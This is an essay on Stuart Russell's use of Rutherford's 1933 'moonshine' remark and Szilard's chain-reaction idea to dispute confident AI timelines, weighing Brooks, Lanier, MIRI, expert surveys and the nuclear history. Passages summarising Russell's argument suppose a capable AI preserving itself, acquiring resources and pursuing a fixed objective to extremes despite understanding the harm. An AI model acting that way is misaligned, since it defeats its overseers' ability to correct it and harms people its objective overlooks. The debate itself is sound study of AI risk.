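# Stuart Russell's argument from Rutherford and Szilard against confident AI timelines

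## The 1933 episode and what Russell uses it to argue

Stuart Russell's argument from Rutherford and Szilard is about how much to trust experts who call a future technology impossible or very distant. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, by the usual account, the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, the process used in both reactors and atomic bombs. Since 2014 Russell, a computer scientist, has used the episode to argue against colleagues who think superintelligent AI (AI that makes better decisions than humans in practically all fields) is centuries away or will never exist.

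Rutherford (1871–1937) discovered the atomic nucleus and the proton. Szilard (1898–1964) was a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany and was living in a London hotel. Russell, who accuses AI researchers of repeating Rutherford's mistake, belongs to the establishment he is criticising. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. Over 1,300 universities use it, according to the Penguin edition of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He was also the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021).

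### The story and the physics

Russell gives his fullest account of the episode in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), a book for general readers. He writes that physicists had known for years that atomic nuclei store immense amounts of energy, but the prevailing view was that nobody could tap it. Rutherford, speaking to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester, dismissed the idea, as he had several times before. He said that anyone who looked for "a source of power in the transformation of the atoms" was "talking moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning over breakfast at the Imperial Hotel on Russell Square, went for a walk, and came up with the chain reaction. In Russell's words, the problem went "from impossible to essentially solved" within a day. Szilard applied for a patent on a reactor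 in 1934 and kept the patent secret, and France issued the first patent for a nuclear weapon in 1939. Russell refers readers to Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1987) for background. Both Rutherford's exact words and the phrase "essentially solved" are open to doubt.

Szilard's idea could matter so much because it offered a way to keep nuclear reactions going without firing a particle for each one. Experimenters at the time set off reactions by firing charged particles such as protons at a target. Nuclei are positively charged and repel protons, so most shots fail, and the experimenter has to supply the energy for every shot. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Szilard saw that if a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two or more, those neutrons could strike further nuclei and continue the process.

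If each reaction sets off two more, the *n*th generation contains 2ⁿ reactions. The tenth generation has about a thousand, and the eightieth has 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The chain grows as long as each reaction sets off more than one other on average. At an average of 1.1, a single reaction grows to about two thousand by the eightieth generation, while at 0.9, ten thousand reactions dwindle to about two. In 1933 Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction, but no known material could sustain one. Fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium, made a chain reaction practicable, but it was not discovered until December 1938.

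### The comment at Edge, 2014

Russell brought the episode into a debate about AI in November 2014. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), published in the online magazine Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had argued that AI techniques are useful and that the harm comes from a mythology around them, a quasi-religious belief in a coming race of superior machines. He thought that cheap, 3-D-printed assassination drones would be about as dangerous whether disaffected teenagers or an AI program sent them out, because the danger lies in the drone. He also objected to inferring from fast progress that the goal is close, when nobody knows how far away it is. Edge's editor, John Brockman, invited comments of up to 500 words. The contributors included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Russell.

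Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, opened with Szilard's recollection of an evening in March 1939. After demonstrating that neutrons could induce fission in uranium, Szilard had gone home with little doubt that "the world was headed for grief". Russell then went back to Rutherford's speech and Szilard's walk, and concluded that the gap between an authoritative statement of impossibility and the insight that overturns it may sometimes be "measured not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours". The word "sometimes" limits his claim. Russell denied that an expert's "centuries" settles the matter, but he gave no estimate of his own.

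He also said that none of this proves AI will end the world, and in the same sentence he mentioned two other feared catastrophes, "gray goo" (runaway self-copying nanomachines) and strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into their own kind). He said nobody needs a proof, only a convincing argument that points to a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". This low bar follows the same reasoning as insurance. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected loss as the certain death of eight million, so a risk of that size deserves attention long before it becomes likely. But someone still has to argue how AI would cause a catastrophe, because one can imagine any number of them. At most, the 1933 episode is a reason for a confident expert not to set the probability at zero; it doesn't show how the catastrophe would happen.

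So Russell spent the rest of the comment on the argument. He set aside versions he found unconvincing, including those based on crude extrapolations of Moore's law (the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip) or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. He worried instead about machines that are simply very good at making decisions, meaning that their actions score highly on a utility function. This function is a numerical measure of how desirable an outcome is, presumably written by a human designer. It may not match what people value, because human values are hard to pin down. Whatever the function, a sufficiently capable system will tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help it finish its task.

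Russell also drew on the mathematics of optimisation. When a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. A farm-management program that maximises the harvest, and whose objective omits the river, will drain the river to gain the last fraction of a percent of yield. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He proposed that AI researchers change their goal from intelligence as such to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", much as fusion researchers treat containment as part of their job.

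In the 2014 comment, Russell uses the episode only to answer the objection that the problem is too remote to think about. He bases his case for danger on misaligned objectives.

### Three uses in *Human Compatible*

Five years later the episode turned up three times in one book, with a different purpose each time.

In the opening chapter, Russell asks whether rapid progress means that machines are about to overtake people. He answers no, because several breakthroughs have to come first, but he warns that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict and uses the events of 1933 to illustrate this. He concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", especially when humanity's future is at stake. He directs this warning at AI researchers who have started to deny that their field can reach its own long-term goals. He compares them to a bus driver who has all of humanity on board,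 admits to driving as hard as he can towards a cliff, and assures the passengers that the gas will run out first.

Russell's bus driver illustrates a difference between AI researchers and Rutherford. Rutherford was studying the nucleus and had no project for extracting power from it, whereas AI researchers are trying, with large budgets, to build the very thing that some of them call unreachable. This makes their assurance stranger than his. Russell adds that he is not claiming that success is certain, and he thinks it "quite unlikely" in the next few years, but preparing for it still seems prudent to him.

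Russell returns to the episode in the third chapter, where he explains why he usually refuses to say when superintelligent AI will arrive. He first notes that earlier predictions failed. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, thought in 1967 that one generation would substantially solve the problem. Russell adds that there is no clear threshold to date, because machines pass humans in one area after another. He also thinks the arrival is inherently unpredictable because it depends on conceptual breakthroughs, which more money, data or computing alone can't replace. He quotes John McCarthy, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that this would take "five to 500 years". Russell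 writes that such breakthroughs are probably as hard to foresee as Szilard's idea, which came a few hours after Rutherford had ruled it out.

Simon and Minsky expected too much too soon and Rutherford expected too little, so the three cases are a reason to distrust confident dates in either direction. They don't support an early date for AI, and Russell's own estimate was late by the standards of his field. At a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015, he suggested that superintelligent AI would probably come within his children's lifetime, which he glosses as something like eighty years. Most researchers in the surveys he cites expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. He therefore makes the comparison with Szilard conditional. If AI needed just one more idea of that kind, superintelligence in some form could arrive "quite suddenly" and people would probably be unprepared, but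 he was fairly confident that it needed several.

In the sixth chapter, Russell argues against the claim that superhuman AI is impossible. His main target is the 2016 AI100 report from a Stanford-based panel, which called superhuman robots probably not "even possible". He compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspects that the motive is partly a wish to make an uncomfortable problem go away and partly an instinct to defend the field against outsiders. He then points out that similar confidence has been wrong before. The physics establishment, personified by Rutherford, was sure that nobody could extract atomic energy, until Szilard's idea showed otherwise.

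The 1933 episode only partly rebuts the claim that superhuman AI is impossible. It shows that eminent people have called a possible thing impossible, but not that superhuman AI is possible, since experts have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual motion. Russell makes a more direct argument, which does not depend on Rutherford, in a parenthesis a few lines earlier. He asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

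Russell also argues that because Szilard's insight came at the start of an arms race with Nazi Germany, there was no chance of developing the technology for the general good. When he quotes the 1939 recollection again in the book, he describes Szilard's experiment as the demonstration of a chain reaction. In 2014 he had described it as neutron-induced fission in uranium, which is a much smaller achievement.

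### The story in interviews

Russell has also told the story aloud, with different details and emphasis. In *Defining Intelligence*, an interview with Edge, Russell (2017) began it before the First World War. H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs that exploded for weeks on end in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), and the chemist Frederick Soddy had understood the danger and campaigned for people to think about it in advance. Rutherford and the rest of the establishment denied that it could ever happen, and then, in Russell's words, "it went from never to sixteen hours". Including these early warnings makes Rutherford look less surprised by events than unwilling to consider the danger. Russell was explaining why his own colleagues did not worry about controlling AI, and he wanted to compare their denial to Rutherford's.

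He then qualified the comparison more sharply than he does anywhere in the book. He did not think the same thing could happen with AI, because AI needs more than one breakthrough. He pointed out that even Szilard's idea took another five or six years to demonstrate. But he called that "an incredibly short time", and said that if superintelligent systems were that far off, researchers would not have solved the control problem by the time the systems arrived. This argument is better than the one from sixteen hours because it works even if the problem was not solved overnight. It requires only that the time between the key idea and a working system can be shorter than the time it takes to make the system safe.

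Talking to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2018, Russell was more explicit about motive. He thought physicists had denied that atomic weapons were possible because they did not want them to be. He called this "motivated cognition", a term from psychology, and applied it to AI researchers, who would find it unsettling to think that their work might end the human race. He repeated Soddy's wartime estimate that a pound of the new explosive would equal 150 tons of dynamite. He also emphasized that, with Hitler already in power, Szilard kept his patent secret, and that by the time anyone might have set up oversight of the technology, the countries concerned were in an arms race and then a war.

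Russell tells the story differently in a later podcast conversation with the writer Kurt Andersen, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*. In this version, a journalist asks Rutherford whether anyone might release the energy of the atom even in 25 or 30 years, and he basically says no. This answer is closer than a flat "impossible" to an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and to what Russell's opponents say. Russell uses Szilard's idea mainly to define a conceptual breakthrough, in which someone has the core idea that "unlocks the next big phase in a technology". He guesses that AI has already had a dozen or twenty of these and may need another five or ten.

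### Three claims

Across these texts Russell uses one story to support three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

Russell claims that a confident dismissal by leading experts can be proved wrong very quickly. One genuine case is enough to establish this, because he claims only that such failures can happen. His claim therefore depends on whether the history of September 1933 is accurate. Even if it is, one case does not show how often experts who say "never" turn out to be wrong.

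Russell also claims that superintelligent AI could arrive suddenly. This claim could be false even if the history is accurate in every detail, because it depends on how many decisive ideas are still missing and how much work remains once they are found. He hedges this claim the most, and in 2017 he came close to withdrawing the comparison altogether.

Russell cares most about the practical claim that people should prepare now, without knowing when superintelligent AI will arrive. His best support for it in *Human Compatible* is an asteroid analogy that doesn't depend on the Szilard story. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take to build. When to begin depends on the size of the harm and the time a solution needs as much as on the date of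 arrival. Someone who expects superintelligent AI to come slowly, after many separate advances, can accept this argument. To reject it, they would have to argue that the chance of superintelligent AI is negligible, or that work done today on controlling it would be of no use when it came.

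## The forecasts Russell was answering

The "centuries" in Russell's 2014 comment came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks was running Rethink Robotics that year, and his former company, iRobot, made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, so he knew from experience how little robots understood. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he advised everyone to relax and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". The website Robohub republished the post three days before the date on Lanier's talk.

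### Why Brooks said centuries

Brooks thought people were mistaking progress in one part of AI for progress towards a mind. The recent advances came from deep learning, in which a program learns from large numbers of examples. Such a program could tell whether a picture contained a cat, or predict from a rising temperature that part of a jet engine was about to fail. But it had no concept of a cat. It couldn't work out that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, explain how it recognised a cat, or say what would follow if it were wrong. It didn't want anything either. A malevolent AI would have to intend harm and understand people's goals and behaviour, so it would need all these abilities, and Brooks did not believe that faster computers would supply them.

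Brooks used his own robots to show the gap. The Roomba finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, stops short of stairs, and circles over a dirty patch until its acoustic sensor no longer picks up grit. He thought it might have more volition than any other robot in the world. Yet it treats a person as one more obstacle, and it doesn't know that houses exist or that people have anything to do with the dirt. Rethink Robotics' Baxter robot backs off when it bumps into somebody, but it doesn't connect that person with the one who trained it.

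Brooks also had reasons to think such gaps close slowly. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing millions of logical sentences about the everyday world, but no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of the world from them. Winged aircraft had flown for more than a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Faster computers helped, but the engineers first had to work out the mathematics of stalling. An AI that could outwit people would need a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools, and a deep understanding of humans. Brooks thought each of these was harder than landing on a branch, and expected the work to take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries".

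Brooks's argument is serious, and later events can test it because it lists what is missing. He described the machines of 2014 accurately, but some of his list is now out of date, since current chatbots can explain why a cat is closer to a dog than to a salamander.

It is less clear whether his forecast concerned what Russell feared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought it did not. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, published in January 2015, MIRI replied that a machine can do great damage without malice or consciousness. Its example was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because its trading programs efficiently did something nobody had intended. Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had set off much of the debate,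 were worried about machines that plan extremely well.

Part of Brooks's list still applies without malice, because a machine that outmanoeuvres people has to predict what they will do. Brooks later argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people had given it would also understand the trouble it was causing them. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article adapted from his book, Russell answered that the machine might understand the trouble perfectly well and carry on, because the objective people gave it had left that trouble out. This addresses the charge that the danger makes no sense, but it gives no reason to expect the danger sooner, because such a machine would still need the grasp of human behaviour that Brooks thought so distant.

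### An unknown distance

Brooks's own post contains the best argument against his date. He wrote that the science of AI had hardly started and that "even its time scale is a completely open question". As evidence he cited a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who had analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had predicted no differently from non-experts, and both tended to predict that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. Yet in the next paragraph he wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years.

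In a comment on the blog, which MIRI quoted, Sotala said it was curious to declare that nobody knows and then to state confidently that human-level AI is too far off to worry about. He thought his own paper supported doubt in both directions. Brooks could answer that past forecasts have erred towards dates that are too early, so a sensible forecaster should lean late. That is fair, but it doesn't establish how late. Any list of failed predictions will also consist mostly of early dates, whatever the forecasters' judgement, because those predictions can be proved wrong sooner. A 1970 prediction that AI would come within twenty years had failed by 1990, but a prediction of two hundred years can't fail before 2170 unless AI arrives first.

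A forecast that an event is far off is proved wrong if the event happens early. Russell mentions in *Human Compatible* that some experts had expected no machine to beat the world's best Go players until 2097, if ever. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016 and 2017.

MIRI compared the problem to forecasting the aeroplane. A scientifically literate person in 1850, knowing the long history of failed attempts, could reasonably have doubted that anyone would fly within sixty years. But that person had no grounds for saying that flight was centuries away, because not knowing how to do something doesn't mean it can't be done soon. MIRI added that people wondering about AI could equally be in the position of someone in 1750, with a much longer wait ahead.

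Lanier's talk makes this point more generally. He was responding to the claim that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially and will therefore soon be complete, which he called absurd for anyone who doesn't know "the basic geography" they are crossing. The same reasoning applies to AI. Something that starts from rest and accelerates at a constant rate *a* covers a distance *D* in a time of √(2*D*/*a*). If two people agree on the acceleration but their guesses at the distance differ by a factor of a hundred, their arrival times will differ by a factor of ten, for instance twenty years against two hundred. Measuring the acceleration more carefully won't settle their dispute. An enthusiast who says "soon" and a sceptic who says "centuries" both need an estimate of the distance, and Lanier complained that nobody had one.

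Lanier did not offer a late date in the talk that started the Edge discussion, and he may not have believed in one. According to Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a myth* (2014), a blog post on the debate, he had told Kurt Andersen of *Vanity Fair* that humanlike machines were likely by around 2100. If this second-hand report is right, Lanier, though a sceptic, expected such machines at about the same time as Russell, whose eighty years, counted from 2015, end in the mid-2090s.

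Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, also contributed to that discussion. Russell's 2014 comment credits him with the phrase "miracle of understanding", which Russell uses for the insight that makes an impossible thing possible. A decade later, according to Boyle (2025) in *Prediction*, Myhrvold told an audience in Seattle that AI still couldn't create a new abstract concept, give it meaning and reason about it. He thought human-level AI was three to five miracles away. He said they might come tomorrow, might already have come that night unannounced, or might take another ten years. Russell similarly thinks that several major breakthroughs are still needed and that nobody can predict when they will come.

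### Impossible, distant, or too early to work on

A researcher who tells the public not to worry about superintelligent AI may mean that nobody can ever build it, that it is centuries away, or that it is too far off to be worth working on now. These claims are independent. Someone could think it is possible, expect it in two hundred years, and still want people to start on the problem today.

The AI100 report comes closest to calling human-level AI impossible. Russell quotes a sentence in which the panel contrasted reality with films and saw "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". He took this to be the first time that serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. The sentence is weaker than that, because it includes "probably", refers to a race of robots like the ones in films, and doesn't mention human-level AI. The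 panel had a practical reason to be reassuring. It also warned that if society responds to AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps will slow AI down or drive it underground, which would hinder work on safety. But the report covered only the fourteen years to 2030, so the panel could have stopped at "on the horizon", and according to Russell it gave no argument for "probably even possible".

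Rutherford's moonshine remark most resembles the claim that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, and the 1933 episode is most useful against that claim. But few of Russell's opponents made it. Utopia or Dystopia noted in 2014 that none of the prominent sceptics was calling such intelligence impossible in theory, and Russell's surprise at the AI100 report suggests that he had rarely met the claim among his colleagues.

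The episode is a weaker argument against a forecast of "centuries." It shows that an expert who sees no route to a goal may soon learn of one, which is a reason to be less confident in the date. Brooks could accept that and still think centuries the most likely answer, because he was counting many separate missing abilities, while Szilard needed one idea.

Andrew Ng, a former Stanford professor and a leading expert on machine learning, gave the most memorable version of the claim that it is too early to work on the problem. He said that worrying about superintelligent AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and later changed the example to Alpha Centauri. The comparison has some force, because nobody can plan sensibly for crowding in a settlement that doesn't exist, and people who tried would be neglecting existing problems. The Rutherford and Szilard episode has no direct bearing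 on this claim.

Russell replies to Ng that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas governments and companies are putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a project to send the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe. Taking Ng literally, he adds that Mars can support no one, so even one astronaut would overpopulate it, which is why the groups planning to send a handful of people are working on life support.

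Russell mainly replies with the analogy of an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. He adds that NASA already works on deflecting asteroids, although it knows of none that poses a significant risk in the next hundred years. MIRI had similarly argued that learning general AI is 200 years away would be little comfort if safe general AI turned out to be 250 years away. The problem is the gap between the two dates, and a distant arrival doesn't close it. So even if Brooks was right about the date, that wouldn't mean safety work can wait.

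In May 2019, Brooks made the strongest objection to preparing now, which is that nobody knows what to prepare for. His post "AGI Has Been Delayed" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as versatile as a person) drew on the example of self-driving cars, which were arriving decades later than their promoters had promised. A short blog note, *AI has been delayed*, gives his forecast as no human-level AI before 2300, in line with what he had said in 2014. It also quotes him as saying that if such AI is a long way off, "we can not say anything sensible today" about its promises or threats, because people will have greatly changed their world before it comes. He therefore preferred to worry about climate change, plastic in the oceans and ageing populations.

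Astronomers who find an asteroid on a collision course can work on a defence decades ahead because they know its orbit and date of impact and can estimate its size. Nobody in 2019 had a comparable description of superintelligent AI, so Russell's asteroid comparison doesn't show that researchers can usefully start work now. His case for starting now has to rest on his claim that the danger lies in a design researchers already use, which he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. If he is right, researchers can begin replacing the model without knowing what later systems will look like. If superintelligent AI works in a way unrelated to fixed objectives, much of their effort will be wasted. Russell and Brooks's disagreement about working now depends more on whether the danger comes from the standard model than on dates.

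### How many experts said centuries

The mid-century date that Russell gives for most researchers comes from surveys. In a 2013 survey described by MIRI, the most cited authors in AI estimated when machines would do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human", assuming that nothing seriously disrupted scientific progress. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070.

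By those figures, Brooks was well outside the mainstream. At least half of the respondents were 90% confident of human-level AI by 2070, leaving a 10% chance that it would come later or never. The medians don't show how many of the others agreed with Brooks, and a survey of the most cited authors may miss people like him who build robots for a living.

The survey also undermines the idea that people worried about AI because they thought it was close. MIRI said in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) that many of its researchers, and Bostrom too, expected human-level AI later than the leading AI scientists did. Bostrom thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would not exist by 2075, or even by 2100. MIRI wanted safety work to begin early because it expected the problem to require several decades of preparation.

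Other support for "centuries" is weaker than it looks. Brooks cited Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, who had said that neuroscientists might need decades or even hundreds of years to understand the deep principles of the brain. That would delay AI only if building it required understanding the brain. Russell also quotes a claim in *Popular Science* that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence. All four researchers the magazine interviewed had told it that AI's long-term safety mattered.

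## Whether the problem was solved within hours in 1933

Several versions of Rutherford's moonshine remark survive. They differ on whether he was ruling out atomic power permanently, which is the point that matters most to Russell's argument.

### What Rutherford said

*Nature* summarised the session in *Atomic Transmutation*, signed A. F., on 16 September 1933. The reporter covered Rutherford's remark in one sentence, calling it a "timely word of warning" to people who looked for power in atomic transmutations, since "such expectations are the merest moonshine". Nothing marks these as Rutherford's exact words, and Russell's 2014 quotation doesn't quite match them. In *Human Compatible*, Russell instead quoted the version in *The Times*, which has "talking moonshine".

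The cables that reached New Zealand are less reliable. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) has Rutherford announce that experiments "had proved to be moonshine the hopes" of releasing nature's energy, and the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) ran the same cable under the heading "A theory exploded". Both also say he split the atom into at least eighty constituents, probably a garbled reference to the eighty-odd chemical elements he mentioned. A widely quoted modern version, which New Energy Times prints without a source, has him call the energy of the atom "a very poor kind of thing". *The Times* seems to have called the method poor, not the energy. Rincón Educativo's *Leó Szilárd conceives the idea of the nuclear chain reaction* paraphrases Rutherford as calling one recent experiment an inefficient way to produce energy.

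Two other versions of Rutherford's statement differ in how much he ruled out. In the more careful one, quoted by Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery of fission, he says that anyone who claims people can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" is talking moonshine. A. S. Eve's 1939 biography of Rutherford, quoted in the notes to Szilard's recollections in *England 1933*, has a bolder version. In it, he says that nobody can control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value, and adds, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". He may have said both, since the first describes the present and the second is a forecast.

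Rutherford was right about the methods available at the time. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his Cambridge laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and a newspaper had promised the end of "irksome manual labour". Each split released about 17 million electron volts (MeV, a unit of energy), but only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. If each proton carries 1 MeV, the experiment uses roughly six million times as much energy as it releases. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, compares this to making antimatter at CERN to fuel an engine and describes Rutherford's remark as perfectly reasonable in context.

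Some evidence also suggests that Rutherford kept an open mind in private. Around 1930, according to Badash and colleagues, he told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. They can't tell whether this was idle chatter, though Hankey thought it wasn't. In a lecture in January 1936, Rutherford said that the neutron opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce slow neutrons in quantity using little energy. That is weaker evidence of what he thought in 1933, because Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had discovered in the meantime how effective slow neutrons were. The historian John Jenkin examined the question in a 2011 article in *Physics in Perspective*, and Backreaction cites him for the view that Rutherford was more aware of the possibilities than his remark suggests.

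The physicist Edward Teller remembered no such caution. In an interview for Web of Stories, he described a talk in which Rutherford called people who hoped to release nuclear energy "complete fools" and said it would never happen, because it is so hard to bring nuclei close together. Teller was speaking decades later, admitted that he was paraphrasing, and couldn't remember whether the talk came before or after a conversation with Szilard. He also recalled Rutherford spending twenty minutes or more on almost nothing else, whereas *Nature* described a review of 25 years of research with one sentence of warning, so Teller may have heard a different talk. If he remembered Rutherford's reason correctly, the objection didn't apply to neutrons, which the *Nature* report predicted would become a very powerful weapon of research.

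Russell's phrase "completely impossible" is therefore too strong. Rutherford seems to have thought that atomic power would probably never be practical, and to have said so more bluntly than his evidence allowed. He was still a leading expert who confidently dismissed atomic power, and he was wrong.

The physics establishment was also less united than Russell suggests. Badash and colleagues describe an Associated Press story in which several American scientists, including the physicist I. I. Rabi, agreed with Rutherford. But H. H. Sheldon of New York University refused to believe that the discovery of new principles was over, and Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley thought the trouble was "purely a matter of marksmanship". Francis Aston, whose measurements of atomic masses showed how much energy was available, had told the British Association in 1922 that its release might be the greatest achievement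 of the human race.

### The date of Szilard's idea

Richard Rhodes dates Szilard's idea to Tuesday 12 September 1933 in his opening chapter, *Moonshine*. Szilard's own accounts are less exact. In a 1960 draft, among the papers in *England 1933*, he wrote only that the idea came to him in "the Fall of 1933". In a longer account in the same papers, he recalled reading about Rutherford's speech around the time of the British Association meeting, "which must have been August or September or October 1933". The report set him thinking as he walked the streets of London, and the idea came as a traffic light turned green. He doesn't claim in either account that he had read the newspaper the same morning.

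Other writers date Szilard's idea less precisely than Rhodes or disagree with him. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, writes "one day in September 1933", and a US Department of Energy history, OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, also gives only the month. The Online Archive of California's guide to his papers, *Leo Szilard Papers*, gives October. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, an exhibit drawn from those papers, gives only the year and adds that nobody knows exactly where he crossed the road.

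Badash and colleagues give an order of events that would make it almost impossible for Szilard to have thought of the neutron chain reaction on 12 September. In their account, Rutherford's speech bothered Szilard, who went to Cambridge to propose a different chain reaction to him. Alpha particles (helium nuclei) would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford knew how rarely such collisions succeed and was exasperated. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," Szilard told Teller. Badash and colleagues suggest that this reception may have turned Szilard's thoughts to neutrons, in which case he had the decisive idea after the visit.

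Rhodes's date therefore looks like an inference from the day *The Times* printed its report. The earliest document these accounts cite is a patent application of March 1934, so the contemporary evidence shows only that Szilard had the idea within six months of the speech. He may have had it within hours, but that claim rests on a reconstruction. The difference matters little to Russell's argument, since six months would also be a very short time for a prediction of "never" to last.

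### What the idea lacked

Szilard's idea depended on an element that would give off two neutrons after absorbing one. He recalled that he didn't see at that moment how to find such an element or what experiments he would need.

His first candidate was beryllium. According to the atomic masses published at the time, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the two helium nuclei and one neutron it could break into. The difference in mass would be released as energy, so a passing neutron might be enough to set off the break-up. But the physicist Hans Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium was wrong. Knocking a neutron out of beryllium takes about 1.67 MeV, so beryllium can't keep a chain reaction going.

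Szilard then decided to have all 92 elements tested one by one, which he estimated would cost £2,000. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. Szilard also suggested an experiment with a large mass of beryllium to the physicist Patrick Blackett, who told him that he would get nowhere with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though a Russian physicist might persuade his government to pay.

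Szilard's patents show how far he had got. The historian Alex Wellerstein went through the main one, British patent 630,726, on his blog Restricted Data. Szilard filed it in stages between June 1934 and April 1935 and had it kept secret, and the Patent Office published it only in 1949. It claims a chain reaction carried by neutrons or similar uncharged particles, and a power plant to use the heat. Its main example depends on a "dineutron", two neutrons bound together, which physicists had suggested but never observed. A carbon nucleus absorbs a dineutron and releases a single neutron, which strikes a beryllium nucleus and produces another dineutron. Each round releases about 3.3 MeV but produces only one new dineutron, so the reaction can at best continue at a constant rate.

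The patent also covers the case where one neutron releases two. Szilard gave beryllium as an example and said he could build the device if he knew which elements behaved this way. Wellerstein concludes that the patent did not describe a bomb, or really a reactor, and that a physicist in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed it. In *Atomic Patents*, he also rejects the popular belief that Szilard patented the atomic bomb.

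Gene Dannen, a researcher who had tried to find the official file on the patent, disputed this verdict in the comments on Wellerstein's post. He noted that Szilard had named uranium as a possible fuel, and quoted a passage in which Szilard said he could produce an explosion once the material exceeded a critical thickness. Critical size is a real principle of bomb design. Wellerstein replied that Szilard had picked uranium for the wrong reason. The March 1934 application mentions uranium and thorium because they emit alpha particles, but emitting alpha particles doesn't show that an element will release more neutrons when a neutron hits it. Dannen has a good case that Szilard understood what a chain reaction could do, but neither the critical thickness nor the list of candidates shows that he knew how to start one.

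By 1938 Szilard's last hope for a chain reaction was indium, which seemed to have more radioactive forms than it should. Experiments at Rochester, New York, explained these forms without any splitting by neutrons. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he then "abandoned the idea of a chain reaction". On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned the secret patent, asking to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work.

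### What fission supplied

That same month, in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the reaction he had been looking for. Since 1934 Fermi's group and others had been bombarding uranium with neutrons and believed they were making heavier elements. Hahn and Strassmann discovered that one product, which they had taken for radium, was barium, whose nucleus is little more than half as heavy as uranium's. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained the result. A uranium nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid, and an absorbed neutron can stretch it until the electrical repulsion between its two ends tears it apart, releasing about 200 MeV.

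Szilard heard the news of nuclear fission from the physicist Eugene Wigner in January 1939. He saw at once that the fragments would have too many neutrons for their charge and ought to shed some of them. On 26 January he cabled the Admiralty to keep the patent in force.

On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn tested whether uranium fission releases neutrons, using a gram of radium at Columbia University that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. Radium inside a block of beryllium produced slow neutrons, which struck uranium, and the two men looked for fast neutrons, which could have come only from fission. The experiment took an afternoon. They found that uranium gave off about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, according to Szilard's notes in *America 1938 through November 1940*. This meant that a chain reaction might be possible, but they had not yet produced one.

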